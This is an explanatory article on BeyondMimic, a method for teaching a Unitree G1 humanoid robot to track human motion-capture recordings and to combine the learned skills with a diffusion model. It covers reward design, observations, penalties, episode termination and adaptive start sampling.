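# BeyondMimic: teaching a humanoid robot skills from human motion and combining them for new tasks

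## What BeyondMimic is and how robots came to copy human motion

BeyondMimic is a method for teaching a humanoid robot to move by copying recordings of people, and then combining those movements to perform new tasks. Qiayuan Liao, Takara E. Truong and Xiaoyu Huang developed it at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, together with Yuman Gao, Guy Tevet, Koushil Sreenath and C. Karen Liu. Their robot, the G1, is a humanoid sold by the Chinese company Unitree and is about as tall as an eight-year-old child.

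The method has two stages. In the first, the team trains neural networks in a physics simulation to reproduce recorded human movements, then runs them on the physical robot without further training. Each network is a *policy*, which turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. In the second stage, the team trains a diffusion model on the behaviour of the finished policies. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in repeated steps. An operator can steer this model towards goals that were not part of its training.

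Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) report in *BeyondMimic* that the first stage taught the G1 aerial cartwheels (the hands never touch the ground), spin-kicks, flip-kicks and sprinting, using the same training set-up and settings for every skill. With the second stage, the robot followed a joystick, avoided obstacles and filled in the movement between a few given poses.

### Three versions of one paper

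The team posted the first preprint on 11 August 2025 and updated it on each of the next two days. The fourth version, posted on 13 November 2025, is close to a new paper. Its abstract lists aerial cartwheels, spin-kicks and flip-kicks, while the August abstract listed jumping spins, sprinting and ordinary cartwheels. The diffusion model now works with a *latent*, a compressed code that represents the robot's actions. The November version also adds what the team calls motion inpainting, which fills in a motion from a few given poses.

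One reversal matters for anyone comparing the two. In August, Liao and colleagues named the switch from one skill to a very different one as a key limitation, because the model often got stuck in whatever it was doing. In November they listed "seamless task switching" among the things the system can do. Even the author list grew. The August title page has six names and thanks Gao in the acknowledgements, and Gao joins the authors in November. (Liao, Truong and Huang contributed equally; a coin toss settled their order.)

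*Science Robotics* then published the work under the same title (Liao, Truong and colleagues, *BeyondMimic*, 2026). Frontier, an online index of research papers, dates the article 26 August 2026. This date comes from the index rather than the journal, but it fits the press coverage, since the Chinese portal NetEase linked to the article on 28 August in *Science Robotics：机器人会空翻并不稀奇，伯克利、斯坦福团队搞定了“什么时候该空翻”* (网易, 2026). The September date sometimes given for BeyondMimic comes from later coverage, such as *跨校研究推 AI 框架 人形機器人學會高擬真人類動作* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese report of 13 September that retells a piece from the technology site Hackster.io.

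Numbers differ between the versions, sometimes for no obvious reason, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version it came from. The team ran 29 selected motion clips on the physical robot according to the August preprint, and 30 according to Frontier's summary of the later preprint. For the journal article, 网易 (NetEase) gives 21 clips with a total length of about 15 minutes.

### The robot and the recordings

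The G1 is cheap for a humanoid robot. Robotics 24/7's *Unitree Robotics teaches humanoids to dance with motion capture data* reports that the base model costs $16,000, runs at about 2 metres per second and folds up small enough for an adult to lift easily. *G1 Moves*, Experiential Technologies' description of a set of dance and karate recordings for the same robot, gives a height of about 1.3 metres and, for the EDU edition, 29 motorised joints: six in each leg, seven in each arm and three in the waist. An AI coding tool generated that document, but the joint counts do add up to 29. Liao and colleagues did not specify in August which edition they used.

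The robot copies movements recorded by *motion capture*, in which cameras or body-worn sensors track a moving person. The recording lists where each part of the body was at each instant. Film and game studios have made such recordings for decades, and researchers have gathered many of them into shared datasets.

BeyondMimic draws on two of these. LAFAN1 holds 40 recordings of several minutes each, sorted into broad categories such as walking, running, jumping, dancing, fighting, and falling and getting up. For the tracking experiments of August 2025, Liao and colleagues picked 25 of the 40 at random, with at least one from every category, and added a few short clips used in earlier robot projects, including the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration. Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the LAFAN1 recordings, because a three-minute dance may be mostly easy but include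 a cartwheel.

The other dataset, AMASS, is much larger. It contains more than 11,000 sequences from 15 motion-capture collections, all converted to one standard model of the human body, according to an anonymous set of technical notes titled *motion retargeting*. In August the team trained its diffusion model on walking motions from AMASS and LAFAN1. The training data for later versions totaled about 2.5 hours of human movement, according to 商傳媒 and 网易 (NetEase).

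A recording of a person's motion has to be converted to fit a robot's body. This is called *retargeting*. Suppose a man with legs 90 centimetres long takes a 70-centimetre step, and the robot's legs are 60 centimetres long. If the robot puts its feet where the man put his, it has to overstretch. If it copies his joint angles instead, its step shrinks by a third, to about 47 centimetres, and the distance its body travels has to shrink by a third too, or its feet will slide. A robot's joints also have different limits from a person's, and its weight is distributed differently.

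The BeyondMimic team used a version of LAFAN1 that Unitree had already retargeted to its own robots. Researchers are also developing better ways to retarget motion. IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions* describes OmniRetarget, which won the best-paper award at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026. OmniRetarget preserves the relationships between the body, the objects it handles and the ground around it, rather than exact human poses.

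Retargeting produces a *reference motion*, which gives the position and speed of every joint of the robot at each moment. It does not specify how hard each motor should push, and a robot moving through those poses might fall. Some reference motions are beyond what the robot can physically do. *Motion tracking* is the problem of finding motor commands that bring the robot as close to the reference motion as physics allows without letting it fall.

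### How a robot learns one step

BeyondMimic solves this problem with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Suppose the reference motion is a single step with the right foot. The simulated robot starts from a standing pose, and the policy sends commands to its joints. At first these commands are close to random, and the robot collapses within a second. Throughout the attempt, a program computes a score, called the *reward*, which is high when the robot's feet, hands and torso are near their positions in the reference motion and low when they are not.

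In one attempt, the robot happens to lean onto its left leg before lifting its right foot. It stays upright a little longer than usual and collects a little more reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that the commands that produced the lean become more likely in the same situation. The next attempts start from this slightly better policy, and in some of them the robot happens to swing the foot forward. After a very large number of attempts, it takes the step. It learns to shift its weight first without being told to, because lifting a foot that still bears its weight makes it fall and lose reward. The reward also includes penalties, which in BeyondMimic discourage unnatural twitching, needless collisions and dangerous joint positions, according to 商傳媒.

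All of this happens in simulation because a simulated fall breaks nothing and a computer can run many copies of the robot at once, faster than real time. The difficulty comes afterwards, when the same policy has to control a real robot, a step called *sim-to-real transfer*. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, and a joint measured at zero degrees may actually be at one or two. If the learned step depends on the exact grip of the simulated floor, the real foot slides and the robot falls.

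Learning by score makes this worse, since the algorithm will use anything that raises the reward, including errors in the simulator. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* warns that simulated characters tend to exploit quirks of the simulation and so develop behaviours that are "infeasible in the real world". A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator varies friction, weight and other physical properties between attempts, so that only a policy that copes with the whole range scores well. However, a policy trained for such varied conditions tends to move cautiously, and in August Liao and colleagues counted excessive randomisation among the causes of poor motion in earlier work.

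### From simplified physics to imitation

For a long time engineers made humanoids walk by calculation. The full equations for a body with dozens of joints were too slow to solve while the robot was moving, so they replaced the body with a simpler one. In the textbook version the robot is a single weight on a leg without mass, and the weight travels at a constant height $z$ above the floor. If $x$ is the horizontal position of the weight and $p$ that of the foot, gravity $g$ accelerates the weight away from the foot:

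$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{z}\,(x - p)$$

If $z$ is 0.7 metres, a weight that starts at rest one centimetre in front of the foot is two centimetres in front after about a third of a second, and it keeps accelerating away. Walking then reduces to choosing the next foothold in time, which a computer can do many times a second.

The simplification affects how the robot walks. A person's hips rise as the body passes over a nearly straight leg, while a robot that holds its hips level has to keep its knees bent. 网易 (NetEase) lists permanently bent knees, incessant stepping and hard impacts as typical faults of traditional methods. Calculation could still produce spectacular results with enough preparation. The American company Boston Dynamics prepared whole-body trajectories offline for the parkour and dance routines of its Atlas humanoid, starting from hand-made animation. A controller built on a physical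 model of the robot then followed them.

Reinforcement learning lets a robot find movements through training instead of relying on engineers to specify them. In a survey of humanoid control in *Science Robotics*, Gu, Shi and colleagues, including Sreenath of the BeyondMimic team, describe a shift from classical model-based methods to reinforcement learning in large-scale simulation, and then to generative models. BeyondMimic combines the two later approaches, using reinforcement learning first and then a diffusion model, which is a type of generative model.

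Engineers trained early learned controllers without recordings of human motion. They wrote a reward by hand for each task, with terms for things like keeping a set speed, staying upright and saving energy. Robots trained this way could walk robustly on rough ground, but it is hard to write a reward for walking like a person, and each new behaviour needed a new reward and more tuning.

DeepMimic, which Xue Bin Peng, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Michiel van de Panne published in 2018, got around this by basing the reward on a recording. The closer the character is to the recorded pose at each moment, the higher the reward, and the same formula works for a walk or a backflip. In the developers' own account on Robohub, a single demonstration of a spin-kick or a backflip was enough for a simulated character to learn the skill, with results "nearly indistinguishable from mocap" (motion capture).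 BeyondMimic's name alludes to this line of work, and its first stage clearly descends from it.

But DeepMimic's characters were simulated, with motors as strong as they needed and exact data on their position. A real humanoid has weak motors and noisy sensors, and it can only estimate its position.

### Trackers on real robots

The first projects to use motion imitation on real robots trained a policy on a handful of similar recordings and combined the imitation reward with a reward for a specific task. According to Liao and colleagues, this produced four-legged robots that walk or keep goal and two-legged robots that run and jump, each limited to one task in one style.

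By 2025 the field had split over how to do better. One group of projects focused on difficult single motions. ASAP, the source of the Ronaldo clip, tried to close the gap between simulator and reality directly. Its developers ran a policy on the physical robot, recorded where the results differed from the simulation, and trained a second network to correct the simulated actions until the two matched. They then refined the policy in the corrected simulator. This worked, but Liao and colleagues judge that the correction fits little beyond the one short motion it came from, so every new motion requires more hardware experiments. KungfuBot, whose motions include a side kick, and HuB, which covers balancing on one leg, used hand-designed domain randomisation instead of a second network. Their policies also transferred well to hardware, again for single short motions.

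The other group wanted one policy for many motions. Computer animation already had such a system, PHC, and OmniH2O, ExBody and HumanPlus showed that a physical humanoid could work in the same way. The movements came out much worse than in animation. Later systems improved on them by giving something up:

- TWIST tracked motions with good quality, but mainly static ones.
- CLONE and UniTracker concentrated on gentle walking with responsive arms and upper body.
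- GMT managed some dynamic motions. It followed the recorded speed and dropped the recorded path across the floor, so the robot could drift away from where the person had gone, and it added a reward for a regular gait.
- A system by Grandia and colleagues had perhaps the best quality of all, on a small robot and without dynamic motions.

These judgments come from a competing team, which published no side-by-side measurements to support them in August 2025. The general pattern is still plausible, because a policy that has to learn hundreds of movements can earn a decent average score with a cautious version of each, whereas someone who cares about a single kick can tune the training until it looks right. Liao and colleagues concluded that no one had yet shown a full-size humanoid tracking many motions with both high quality and real agility, with Boston Dynamics' Atlas as a possible exception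 for the most dynamic movements. Other trackers have appeared since, including *SuperMimic* (October 2026), which trains in hours on a single graphics processor.

The team set out to close two gaps. The first was the lack of a tracking method that could learn cartwheels and sprints from minutes-long recordings, keep the performer's style, and use the same settings for every motion. With such a method, adding a skill would only require adding a recording.

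The other problem was how to use the skills once the robot had learned them. A tracking policy needs a reference motion for every moment, and there is no recording to follow when someone pushes a joystick to the left or puts a chair in the way. A robot that can copy both a walk and a roll also has no way to decide when to use each. Simulated characters could already recombine learned movements to reach new goals, but they had idealised physics and perfect knowledge of their surroundings. Liao and colleagues wanted a physical robot to do the same with a single network that takes each new goal as a simple formula and needs no retraining.

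## What the robot is asked to copy, and how it is rewarded

The software starts from the pelvis in the reference motion and works outwards, joint by joint, to calculate where each rigid part of the robot should be and how fast it should be moving. Roboticists call a rigid part, such as a forearm or shin, a *body*, and call its position and orientation together its *pose*. Recordings often have fewer frames per second than the robot has control steps. *∇Mimic* (2026), a later tracker that reuses BeyondMimic's reward, for example, interpolates clips from 30 frames per second to match 50 control steps per second.

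### Targets that move with the robot

The simplest target for a hand is its recorded position in the room. *Residual Force Control for Agile Human Behavior Imitation and Extended Motion Synthesis* (2020) describes a reward of this kind for simulated characters, following DeepMimic. Errors in the room positions of the end effectors (hands and feet) and the centre of mass account for 60% of the reward's total weight.

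That suits a simulated character that stays on its path. A physical robot slips, gets pushed and misjudges its own position. Suppose halfway through a dance it stands 0.3 metres to the left of where it should be. All its targets are now 0.3 metres too far to the right. The robot can step back into place at once, which breaks the rhythm of the dance, or it can lean and reach for the targets, which spoils its posture and may topple it. Liao and colleagues regard some drift as inevitable on hardware, so they let the targets drift with the robot.

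They pick one body as the *anchor*, usually the pelvis or the torso. Targets for the other bodies keep the height they have in the recording, but take their horizontal position and heading from the robot's own anchor. With the subscript m for quantities from the reference motion, the target position and orientation of body $b$ are

$$\hat p_b = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ z_{\mathrm m} \end{pmatrix} + R_\Delta\,\bigl(p_{b,\mathrm m} - p_{\mathrm{anchor},\mathrm m}\bigr), \qquad \hat R_b = R_\Delta\,R_{b,\mathrm m}$$

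Here $x$ and $y$ are the actual horizontal coordinates of the robot's anchor, $z_{\mathrm m}$ is the anchor's height in the recording, and $R_\Delta$ is a rotation about the vertical axis by the difference in heading between the robot and the recording.

For example, suppose the reference torso is 0.80 metres above an origin on the floor and faces along the $x$ axis, with $y$ pointing left and $z$ up. The reference left hand is at (0.40, 0.20, 1.00), in metres. The robot has drifted 0.30 metres to the left and turned 10 degrees to the left. The rotation changes the hand's horizontal offset from (0.40, 0.20) to about (0.36, 0.27), and adding the drift puts the new target at (0.36, 0.57, 1.00). A robot that holds exactly the recorded posture has its hand on this target. With the old target, the same posture would count as a 0.37-metre error.

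The hand target is designed to stay at 1.00 metre even if the robot's knees sag and its torso sinks by 5 centimetres, which gives the hand a 5-centimetre error. A flat floor is the same everywhere and in every direction, so a dance performed a step to the left is still the same dance. Changes in height and tilt matter, however, because of gravity. If the targets sank and tilted with the robot, a robot lying on its side could earn the full reward for posture.

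(The August 2025 preprint prints the transform more compactly, as $T_\Delta T_{\mathrm{anchor},\mathrm m}^{-1} T_{b,\mathrm m}$, where each $T$ is a full pose. Read literally, that product also strips out the reference anchor's own rotation, so a robot exactly on its reference would get wrong targets whenever the torso leaned. The accompanying text describes preserving height, aligning heading and moving the origin under the robot, which is what the formula above does.)

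Target velocities stay as they are in the recording, including their direction in the room. If the recorded motion runs at 2 metres per second and the robot matches that speed but has turned 10 degrees, its velocity error is about 0.35 metres per second. The robot is therefore still rewarded somewhat more for running in the original direction, even though the targets allow for drift in its position.

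The anchor's own target is still the recorded pose in the room, so the robot can dance in the right style wherever it is and measure how far it has strayed from that pose.

Liao and colleagues track only some of the humanoid's bodies, because many are close together and tracking them all would be redundant. They did not list their selection in August, but later projects that adopt the scheme, including ∇Mimic's tracker and the object-handling system in *VIRGO* (2026), track 14 bodies. A Japanese guide to Unitree's own training code, *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)*, lists them as the pelvis, the torso, and one body at each hip, knee, ankle, shoulder, elbow and wrist.

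### What the policy receives

At each control step the policy receives a single snapshot, with no memory of earlier ones. For a G1 with 29 joints it comes to 160 numbers:

- the joint positions and velocities of the reference motion at that moment (58 numbers)
- the anchor's error, with three numbers for position and six for orientation (9)
- the linear and angular velocity of the robot's root, normally the pelvis, from the robot's own point of view (6)
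- the robot's own joint positions and velocities (58)
- the policy's previous action (29)

Liao and colleagues include the first item, the joint positions and velocities from the recording, only as a signal of how far the motion has progressed. The reward contains no joint angles from the recording, so the policy can bend an elbow differently if this puts the hand in the right place. Joint positions alone can be ambiguous as a timing signal, since a swinging arm passes through the same angle on the way forward and on the way back, but the velocities distinguish the two.

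Some independent evidence suggests that the velocities help. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained G1 policies on 11,151 motions, changing one design choice at a time, and tested each variant in simulation on 1,024 further motions. Removing the reference joint velocities increased the error in body positions by 9% and the error in joint velocities by 15%, but every variant still completed every test motion without a fall.

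In the same study, removing the last ten time steps from the policy's input raised errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base by 38% to 50%, and errors in the individual bodies by 10% to 11%. The result probably applies less to BeyondMimic, which uses a single snapshot but gives its policy the robot's linear velocity and position error directly. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's policy receives neither, and a short history lets a network infer some of what is missing. They also trained one policy for thousands of motions, whereas BeyondMimic's first stage trains a separate policy for each recording.

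The orientation part of the anchor error measures how far the robot is leaning compared with the recording, which the policy needs for balance. The position part gives the policy the direction back to the path.

Position is also the hardest thing for the robot to determine. Encoders measure its joint angles and a gyroscope measures how fast it is rotating, but no sensor directly measures its speed across the floor. The robot has to estimate that speed, typically by assuming that a foot on the ground is not moving. When the estimate is poor, Liao and colleagues allow the policy to omit two inputs, the position part of the anchor error and the root's linear velocity, which leaves 154 numbers. They used this reduced set for some motions with unusual contacts, such as getting up from the ground. Without those two inputs, the robot can still balance and keep the posture, but it can't detect that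 it has drifted off course.

Later developers have often used the reduced set as their standard. UniLab, a package of robot training environments, has a G1 variant meant for real hardware that drops these two inputs because they are unavailable on the robot, and supplies a history of sensor readings. The tracker in *∇Mimic* likewise keeps only the orientation part of the anchor error. It adds the last ten sensor readings and the next ten frames of the reference motion, so its policy can prepare for a jump.

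### The critic

A second network, the *critic*, is used only during training. It predicts, from the current situation, how much reward the robot will collect. If the critic predicts 50 points and the robot collects 60, the training algorithm makes the commands the policy just tried more likely. If the robot collects 40, the algorithm makes them less likely. Without this prediction, the algorithm would have trouble distinguishing a good command from a mediocre one tried during an easy stretch of the dance.

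Since the critic never runs on the robot, it can use information that is available only in simulation. In BeyondMimic it receives everything the policy receives, plus the pose of each body relative to the anchor. The policy has to infer the hand's position from a chain of joint angles, while the critic receives that position directly and can relate it to the reward. Engineers call this an *asymmetric actor-critic*, where the actor is the policy. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman give their critic more information, including noise-free sensor readings, the friction of the ground and whether each foot is touching it.

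An alternative is to train a "teacher" policy on the privileged information first, then use it to guide a second policy that has only the robot's sensors. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman compared the two approaches. Using a teacher reduced errors in body orientation by 8% and in joint position by 6%, but it increased the error in base orientation by 8%, left the error in body position unchanged and required a second full training run. BeyondMimic's simpler approach therefore seems to lose little accuracy.

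### The score for each moment

The reward consists mostly of four measures of error, for position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. The orientation error of a body is the angle of the single rotation that would bring it to its target. For each measure, the program squares the error of every tracked body, averages the squares over the bodies, and converts the average $\bar e$ to a score between 0 and 1:

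$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar e}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how large an error can get before the score falls sharply. Liao and colleagues chose its four values by experiment but did not report them in August. *PHUMA* (2025), which presents a dataset of humanoid motion, restates BeyondMimic's reward with values of 0.3 metres for position, 0.4 radians for orientation, 1 metre per second for linear velocity and $\pi$ radians per second for angular velocity. *ContactMimic* (2026), on handling objects, and *TaskNPoint* (2026), on teaching a humanoid a tennis backhand, use the same values.

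With $\sigma$ at 0.3 metres, a root-mean-square position error of 0.1 metres scores $\exp(-0.01/0.09)$, or 0.89. An error of 0.3 metres scores $\exp(-1)$, or 0.37. The other measures work the same way:

| Root-mean-square error in | Scores 0.89 | Scores 0.37 | Scores 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| Orientation | 8° | 23° | 46° |
| Linear velocity | 0.33 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
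| Angular velocity | 60°/s | 180°/s | 360°/s |

The curve is nearly flat close to the target. Reducing a position error from 2 centimetres to 1 adds only 0.003 to the score, while reducing it from 30 centimetres to 20 adds 0.27. Correcting large errors therefore raises the score much more than refining small ones. The curve is also nearly flat far from the target, so a robot whose bodies are a metre off scores almost zero and gains almost nothing by moving them ten centimetres closer.

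Averaging before the exponential also means that a large error in one body lowers the score only slightly. If 13 of the 14 bodies are exactly right and one hand is 30 centimetres off, the position score is still 0.93. The score is lower if all 14 bodies are 10 centimetres off.

The four scores count equally, so a robot that matches its targets perfectly earns 4 points at each moment. Liao and colleagues also describe an optional score for the anchor's position and orientation in the room, which rewards the robot for staying on the recorded path. ContactMimic's version gives position and orientation a weight of 0.5 each, which raises the maximum to 5. In the earlier example, a robot standing still in perfect posture, 0.3 metres and 10 degrees off its path, would lose about 0.4 of the 5 points. That is enough to make returning to the path worthwhile, but small compared with what the robot would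 lose by falling over on the way. If every target stayed fixed in the room, the same robot would also lose more than 0.6 points for the position of its limbs.

### Three penalties

Tracking scores alone would permit some habits that damage a physical robot, so the team subtracts three penalties:

$$r = (r_p + r_R + r_v + r_\omega) - (w_L L + w_A A + w_C C)$$

The first bracket contains the four tracking scores. $L$, $A$ and $C$ are the penalties for joint limits, abrupt changes in action and unwanted contact, and each $w$ is a weight.

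The limit penalty applies when a joint comes too close to the end of its range, which PHUMA describes as outside roughly the middle 90%. TaskNPoint multiplies the excess by 10, so a single joint 0.05 radians (3 degrees) past the limit lowers the reward by 0.5.

The smoothness penalty is the squared difference between one action and the next, summed over all joints. Twitching can help the policy earn reward in simulation, where motors do not wear out. With the usual weight of 0.1, changing all 29 commands by 0.1 between two steps subtracts 0.03 points, and changing them by 0.5 subtracts 0.73. Because the difference is squared, the policy can move quickly with little penalty as long as its commands change gradually.

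The contact penalty counts the bodies, other than the end effectors, that press against another part of the robot with more than a set force. Later projects often count contact with the ground as well, and exempt the ankles and wrists. Without this exemption, a handstand or an ordinary cartwheel would be penalized at every step. The Japanese guide describes a weight of 0.1 per body, kept deliberately small because dances sometimes involve touching the floor. A robot that kneels as the recording requires therefore loses a little reward, but much less than it would by not kneeling.

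The August preprint gives no numbers for the three weights, and projects that reuse the reward choose different values. For joint limits, *∇Mimic* uses a weight of 2, while *PHUMA* uses 100. This fifty-fold difference may be tolerable because neither project penalizes a joint that stays within its range. Some developers add their own penalties, such as the very small ones for joint acceleration and motor torque in *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)*.

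All these formulas date from August 2025. Later descriptions of the method are less detailed but consistent with them. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which appeared two months after the November revision, presents a robot training framework that includes a new implementation of BeyondMimic's tracking task. It lists rewards for the root's global pose, relative body poses and body velocities, and a penalty for self-collision. The Taiwanese press report on the journal article lists the same three penalties as the August text.

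### When an attempt ends

An attempt, or *episode*, ends early if the robot has fallen or lost the motion. The program checks two things:

- whether the anchor's height or its tilt (forwards, backwards or sideways) differs too much from the reference
- whether any hand or foot is at the wrong height by a large margin

*VICAR* (2026), which teaches robots from video and bases its reward partly on BeyondMimic's, sets both height limits at 0.25 metres. For tilt, it compares the direction of gravity relative to the robot with the direction in the reference, and ends the episode when the difference exceeds 0.8. If the difference is the distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1, the robot may tilt about 47 degrees away from the reference. If only the arrows' vertical components count, a robot that should be upright may lean by up to 78 degrees. The Japanese guide treats the 0.8 as radians,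 which is about 45 degrees.

Falling needs no separate penalty, because when an episode ends early the robot loses any reward it could have earned in the rest of it. Ending early also saves computing time, since a robot that has fallen mid-sprint is on the flat outer part of the reward curve, where it has little to learn. The height check on hands and feet makes up for the leniency of the average, at least for vertical errors. A hand that hangs 30 centimetres too low lowers the position score by only 0.07 points, but it ends the attempt.

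Both checks compare the robot with the reference at that moment, so the robot may lie down whenever the person in the recording does. A fixed rule, such as ending the episode when the head drops below a certain height, would prevent crawling and getting up from the floor.

Horizontal drift never ends an episode, which is consistent with using targets that move with the robot. Some earlier projects counted an attempt as a failure once the root was more than half a metre from its target position in the room. *SONIC* (2025), which trains a tracker on a much larger collection of motions, also drops that criterion from its measure of success. It counts an attempt as a failure when the height of the root or an end effector is off by more than 0.25 metres.

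When an attempt ends early, the robot restarts from a pose in the recording, with small random changes to its position and speed. The choice of pose depends on which parts of the motion have been going badly.

### One reward for every motion

As in DeepMimic, everything specific to a movement comes from the recording. The reward contains no target speed, footstep rhythm or rule about when each foot should touch the ground.

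More specific reward terms can help with some motions and hinder others. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's reward discourages feet from slipping, which suits walking but works against the Moonwalk, one of the dances Liao and colleagues ran on the physical robot. GMT's reward for a regular gait doesn't apply in the middle of a cartwheel. Each additional term also adds a weight to balance against the others.

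The equal weights work because each error is first divided by its own $\sigma$. This puts metres and radians on a common scale, so one nominal error in position reduces the reward by the same amount as one in orientation. A dance and a sprint then differ in which scores are hard to earn, and no one has to decide in advance which scores should matter more.

HybridRobotics says users of its public software, *BeyondMimic Motion Tracking Code*, can train any motion in LAFAN1 for a real robot "without tuning any parameters". It describes the reward as DeepMimic's reward functions plus smoothing terms. How much of BeyondMimic's success comes from the reward is unclear. In August, Liao and colleagues switched off only one part of the tracking method for comparison, the rule for choosing where episodes start, so they have no measurements of what the anchor transform or the short list of penalties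 contributes.

Others have reused the reward, which is indirect evidence that it generalises. More than a year after the first preprint, *VIRGO* still scored 14 bodies against targets aligned to the robot's horizontal position and heading, but its developers had to add terms for the position of moving objects and for making the intended contacts. *ContactMimic* adds a term for the distance between the robot's body and the part of the object it should touch, with three times the weight of any single tracking score. Contact needs its own terms because a 10-centimetre error in hand position, which hardly matters in a dance, is enough to miss a door handle.

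## Practising the hard parts of a long motion

Every training attempt starts from some moment of the recording, and the simplest rule is to make all moments equally likely. Liao and colleagues describe this as common in earlier work, including ASAP and PHC. The rule does little harm for a side kick that lasts a few seconds, but in a three-minute dance with one cartwheel, the robot spends most of its practice on steps it has already learned.

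Suppose the cartwheel takes three seconds, or 1.7% of the dance, and an attempt lasts at most ten seconds. Early in training, the robot falls about half a second into the cartwheel. An attempt that starts there ends after about 25 control steps, while an attempt on an easy stretch runs for the full 500. Even counting attempts that start earlier and run into the cartwheel, roughly 0.4% of the training data comes from it. Starting every attempt at the first frame would be even worse, because the robot would have to get through everything before the cartwheel to try it once.

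The idea of practising more where training goes badly predates BeyondMimic. *Learning a Single Policy for Diverse Behaviors on a Quadrupedal Robot* describes a four-legged robot that imitates walking, jumping, sitting and lying, with a sampling rule that balances behaviours it has mastered against those it has not. BeyondMimic applies the idea to parts of a single recording.

### Choosing where to start

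Liao and colleagues divide the recording into one-second bins, so a three-minute dance has about 180. They calculate each bin's failure rate by dividing the number of failures (attempts that ended early) by the number of attempts.

A failure rate measured over a few dozen attempts is noisy, so BeyondMimic smooths it with a moving average that gives recent results more weight than old ones. For example, if the newest result has a weight of 0.1, a bin with a smoothed failure rate of 0.2 rises only to 0.25 after a round with a failure rate of 0.7.

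The robot also needs to practise the run-up to a failure. A robot that lands on its back in second 95 of a dance probably made its mistake in second 94, by stepping too short or leaning too late. If it started every attempt in second 95, it would start close to the recorded pose and speed, and would never learn to reach them by itself. Failures in one bin therefore also count towards the bins just before it, with a weight that shrinks with distance.

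Finally, BeyondMimic spreads a fixed share of the starts evenly over the whole recording, so that training still covers the easy parts. One network performs the entire dance, and changes to its weights that improve the cartwheel can make the walking worse. Machine-learning researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

The probability of starting in bin $s$ is then $p'_s$, where

$$p_s = \frac{\sum_{u=0}^{K-1} \gamma^u\, \bar r_{s+u}}{\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{u=0}^{K-1} \gamma^u\, \bar r_{j+u}}, \qquad p'_s = \frac{\lambda}{S} + (1-\lambda)\,p_s$$

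- $S$ is the number of bins.
- $\bar r_s$ is the smoothed failure rate of bin $s$, taken as zero beyond the end of the recording.
- $K$ is the number of bins that contribute to the sum, including bin $s$ itself.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the decay: a failure $u$ bins later counts $\gamma^u$ times as much as one in bin $s$.
- $\lambda$ is the share of starts spread evenly.

The denominator only makes the probabilities $p_s$ add up to 1. The August 2025 preprint gives no values for $K$, $\gamma$ or $\lambda$.

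(It also defines the failure count by the bin in which an attempt started. The backward credit makes more sense if a failure counts in the bin where it happens. Otherwise a fall in second 95 of an attempt that began in second 94 already counts against second 94, and the formula passes the credit back a second time.)

For example, take a recording of four seconds in which only the third second causes trouble, with $K=2$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$:

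| Bin | Failure rate | Rate plus half the next bin's | $p_s$ | Start probability $p'_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The second bin has no failures of its own but gets almost a third of the starts, because it leads into the third.

The effect is much larger in a long recording. With the same settings and 180 one-second bins, if the robot fails in only one, that bin gets 60% of all starts, compared with 0.56% under uniform sampling. Apart from the hard bin and the one just before it, the remaining 178 bins share about 10%.

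Only the relative failure rates matter. If the hard second's failure rate falls from 0.6 to 0.06 while all others stay at zero, it keeps the same 60% of starts, so the robot goes on practising it until it hardly ever fails. If there are two hard places, practice shifts towards the one that fails more often. Leaving out the evenly spread share, a cartwheel that fails 60% of the time gets twice as many starts as a jump that fails 30% of the time, but only a third as many once its failure rate drops to 10%. When nothing fails, the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, so the software needs a fallback such as uniform sampling.

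### Training with and without it

In August 2025, Liao and colleagues trained policies for five recordings with this scheme and again with uniform sampling. They counted the training iterations (rounds of collecting attempts and updating the network) until the policy could complete the entire motion.

| Recording | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cristiano Ronaldo's celebration (short) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
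| Swallow balance, on one leg (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| First dance (about 3 minutes) | failed at a cartwheel | 8,000 |
| Second dance (about 3 minutes) | failed at a spinning jump | 9,000 |
| Fighting and sports (about 3 minutes) | failed at a balance | 10,000 |

The three failures came after 30,000 iterations, at least three times as many as the adaptive runs needed.

The comparison covers only three of the 25 long recordings the team used, and it gives one number per case, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. The difference between 1,800 and 2,800 iterations could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results on the long recordings, since all three failed with one method and succeeded with the other, by a wide margin.

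The pass mark also favours a method that focuses training on the hardest part of a motion, because a policy that dances well for 170 seconds but falls in the cartwheel counts as a failure, just like one that cannot dance at all. Comparing average reward might have shown a much smaller gap.

Liao and colleagues judged completion in MuJoCo, a physics simulator not used in training. This guards against policies that exploit quirks of the training simulator, but a failure could come from either poor learning or sensitivity to slightly different physics. The test also did not measure how closely the robot followed the motion or how it would perform on hardware. Because the team switched the whole scheme off at once, the results don't separate the effects of the run-up credit, the failure rates and the uniform share.

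A later experiment isolates the effect of practice more cleanly. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, trained a single policy on all 40 LAFAN1 recordings in simulation. Before Chen changed how practice was allocated, most of the late failures came from one recording, in which the robot rolls on the floor and then has to stand up. (The policy that Liao and colleagues trained for this recording alone had completed it in simulation in August 2025.)

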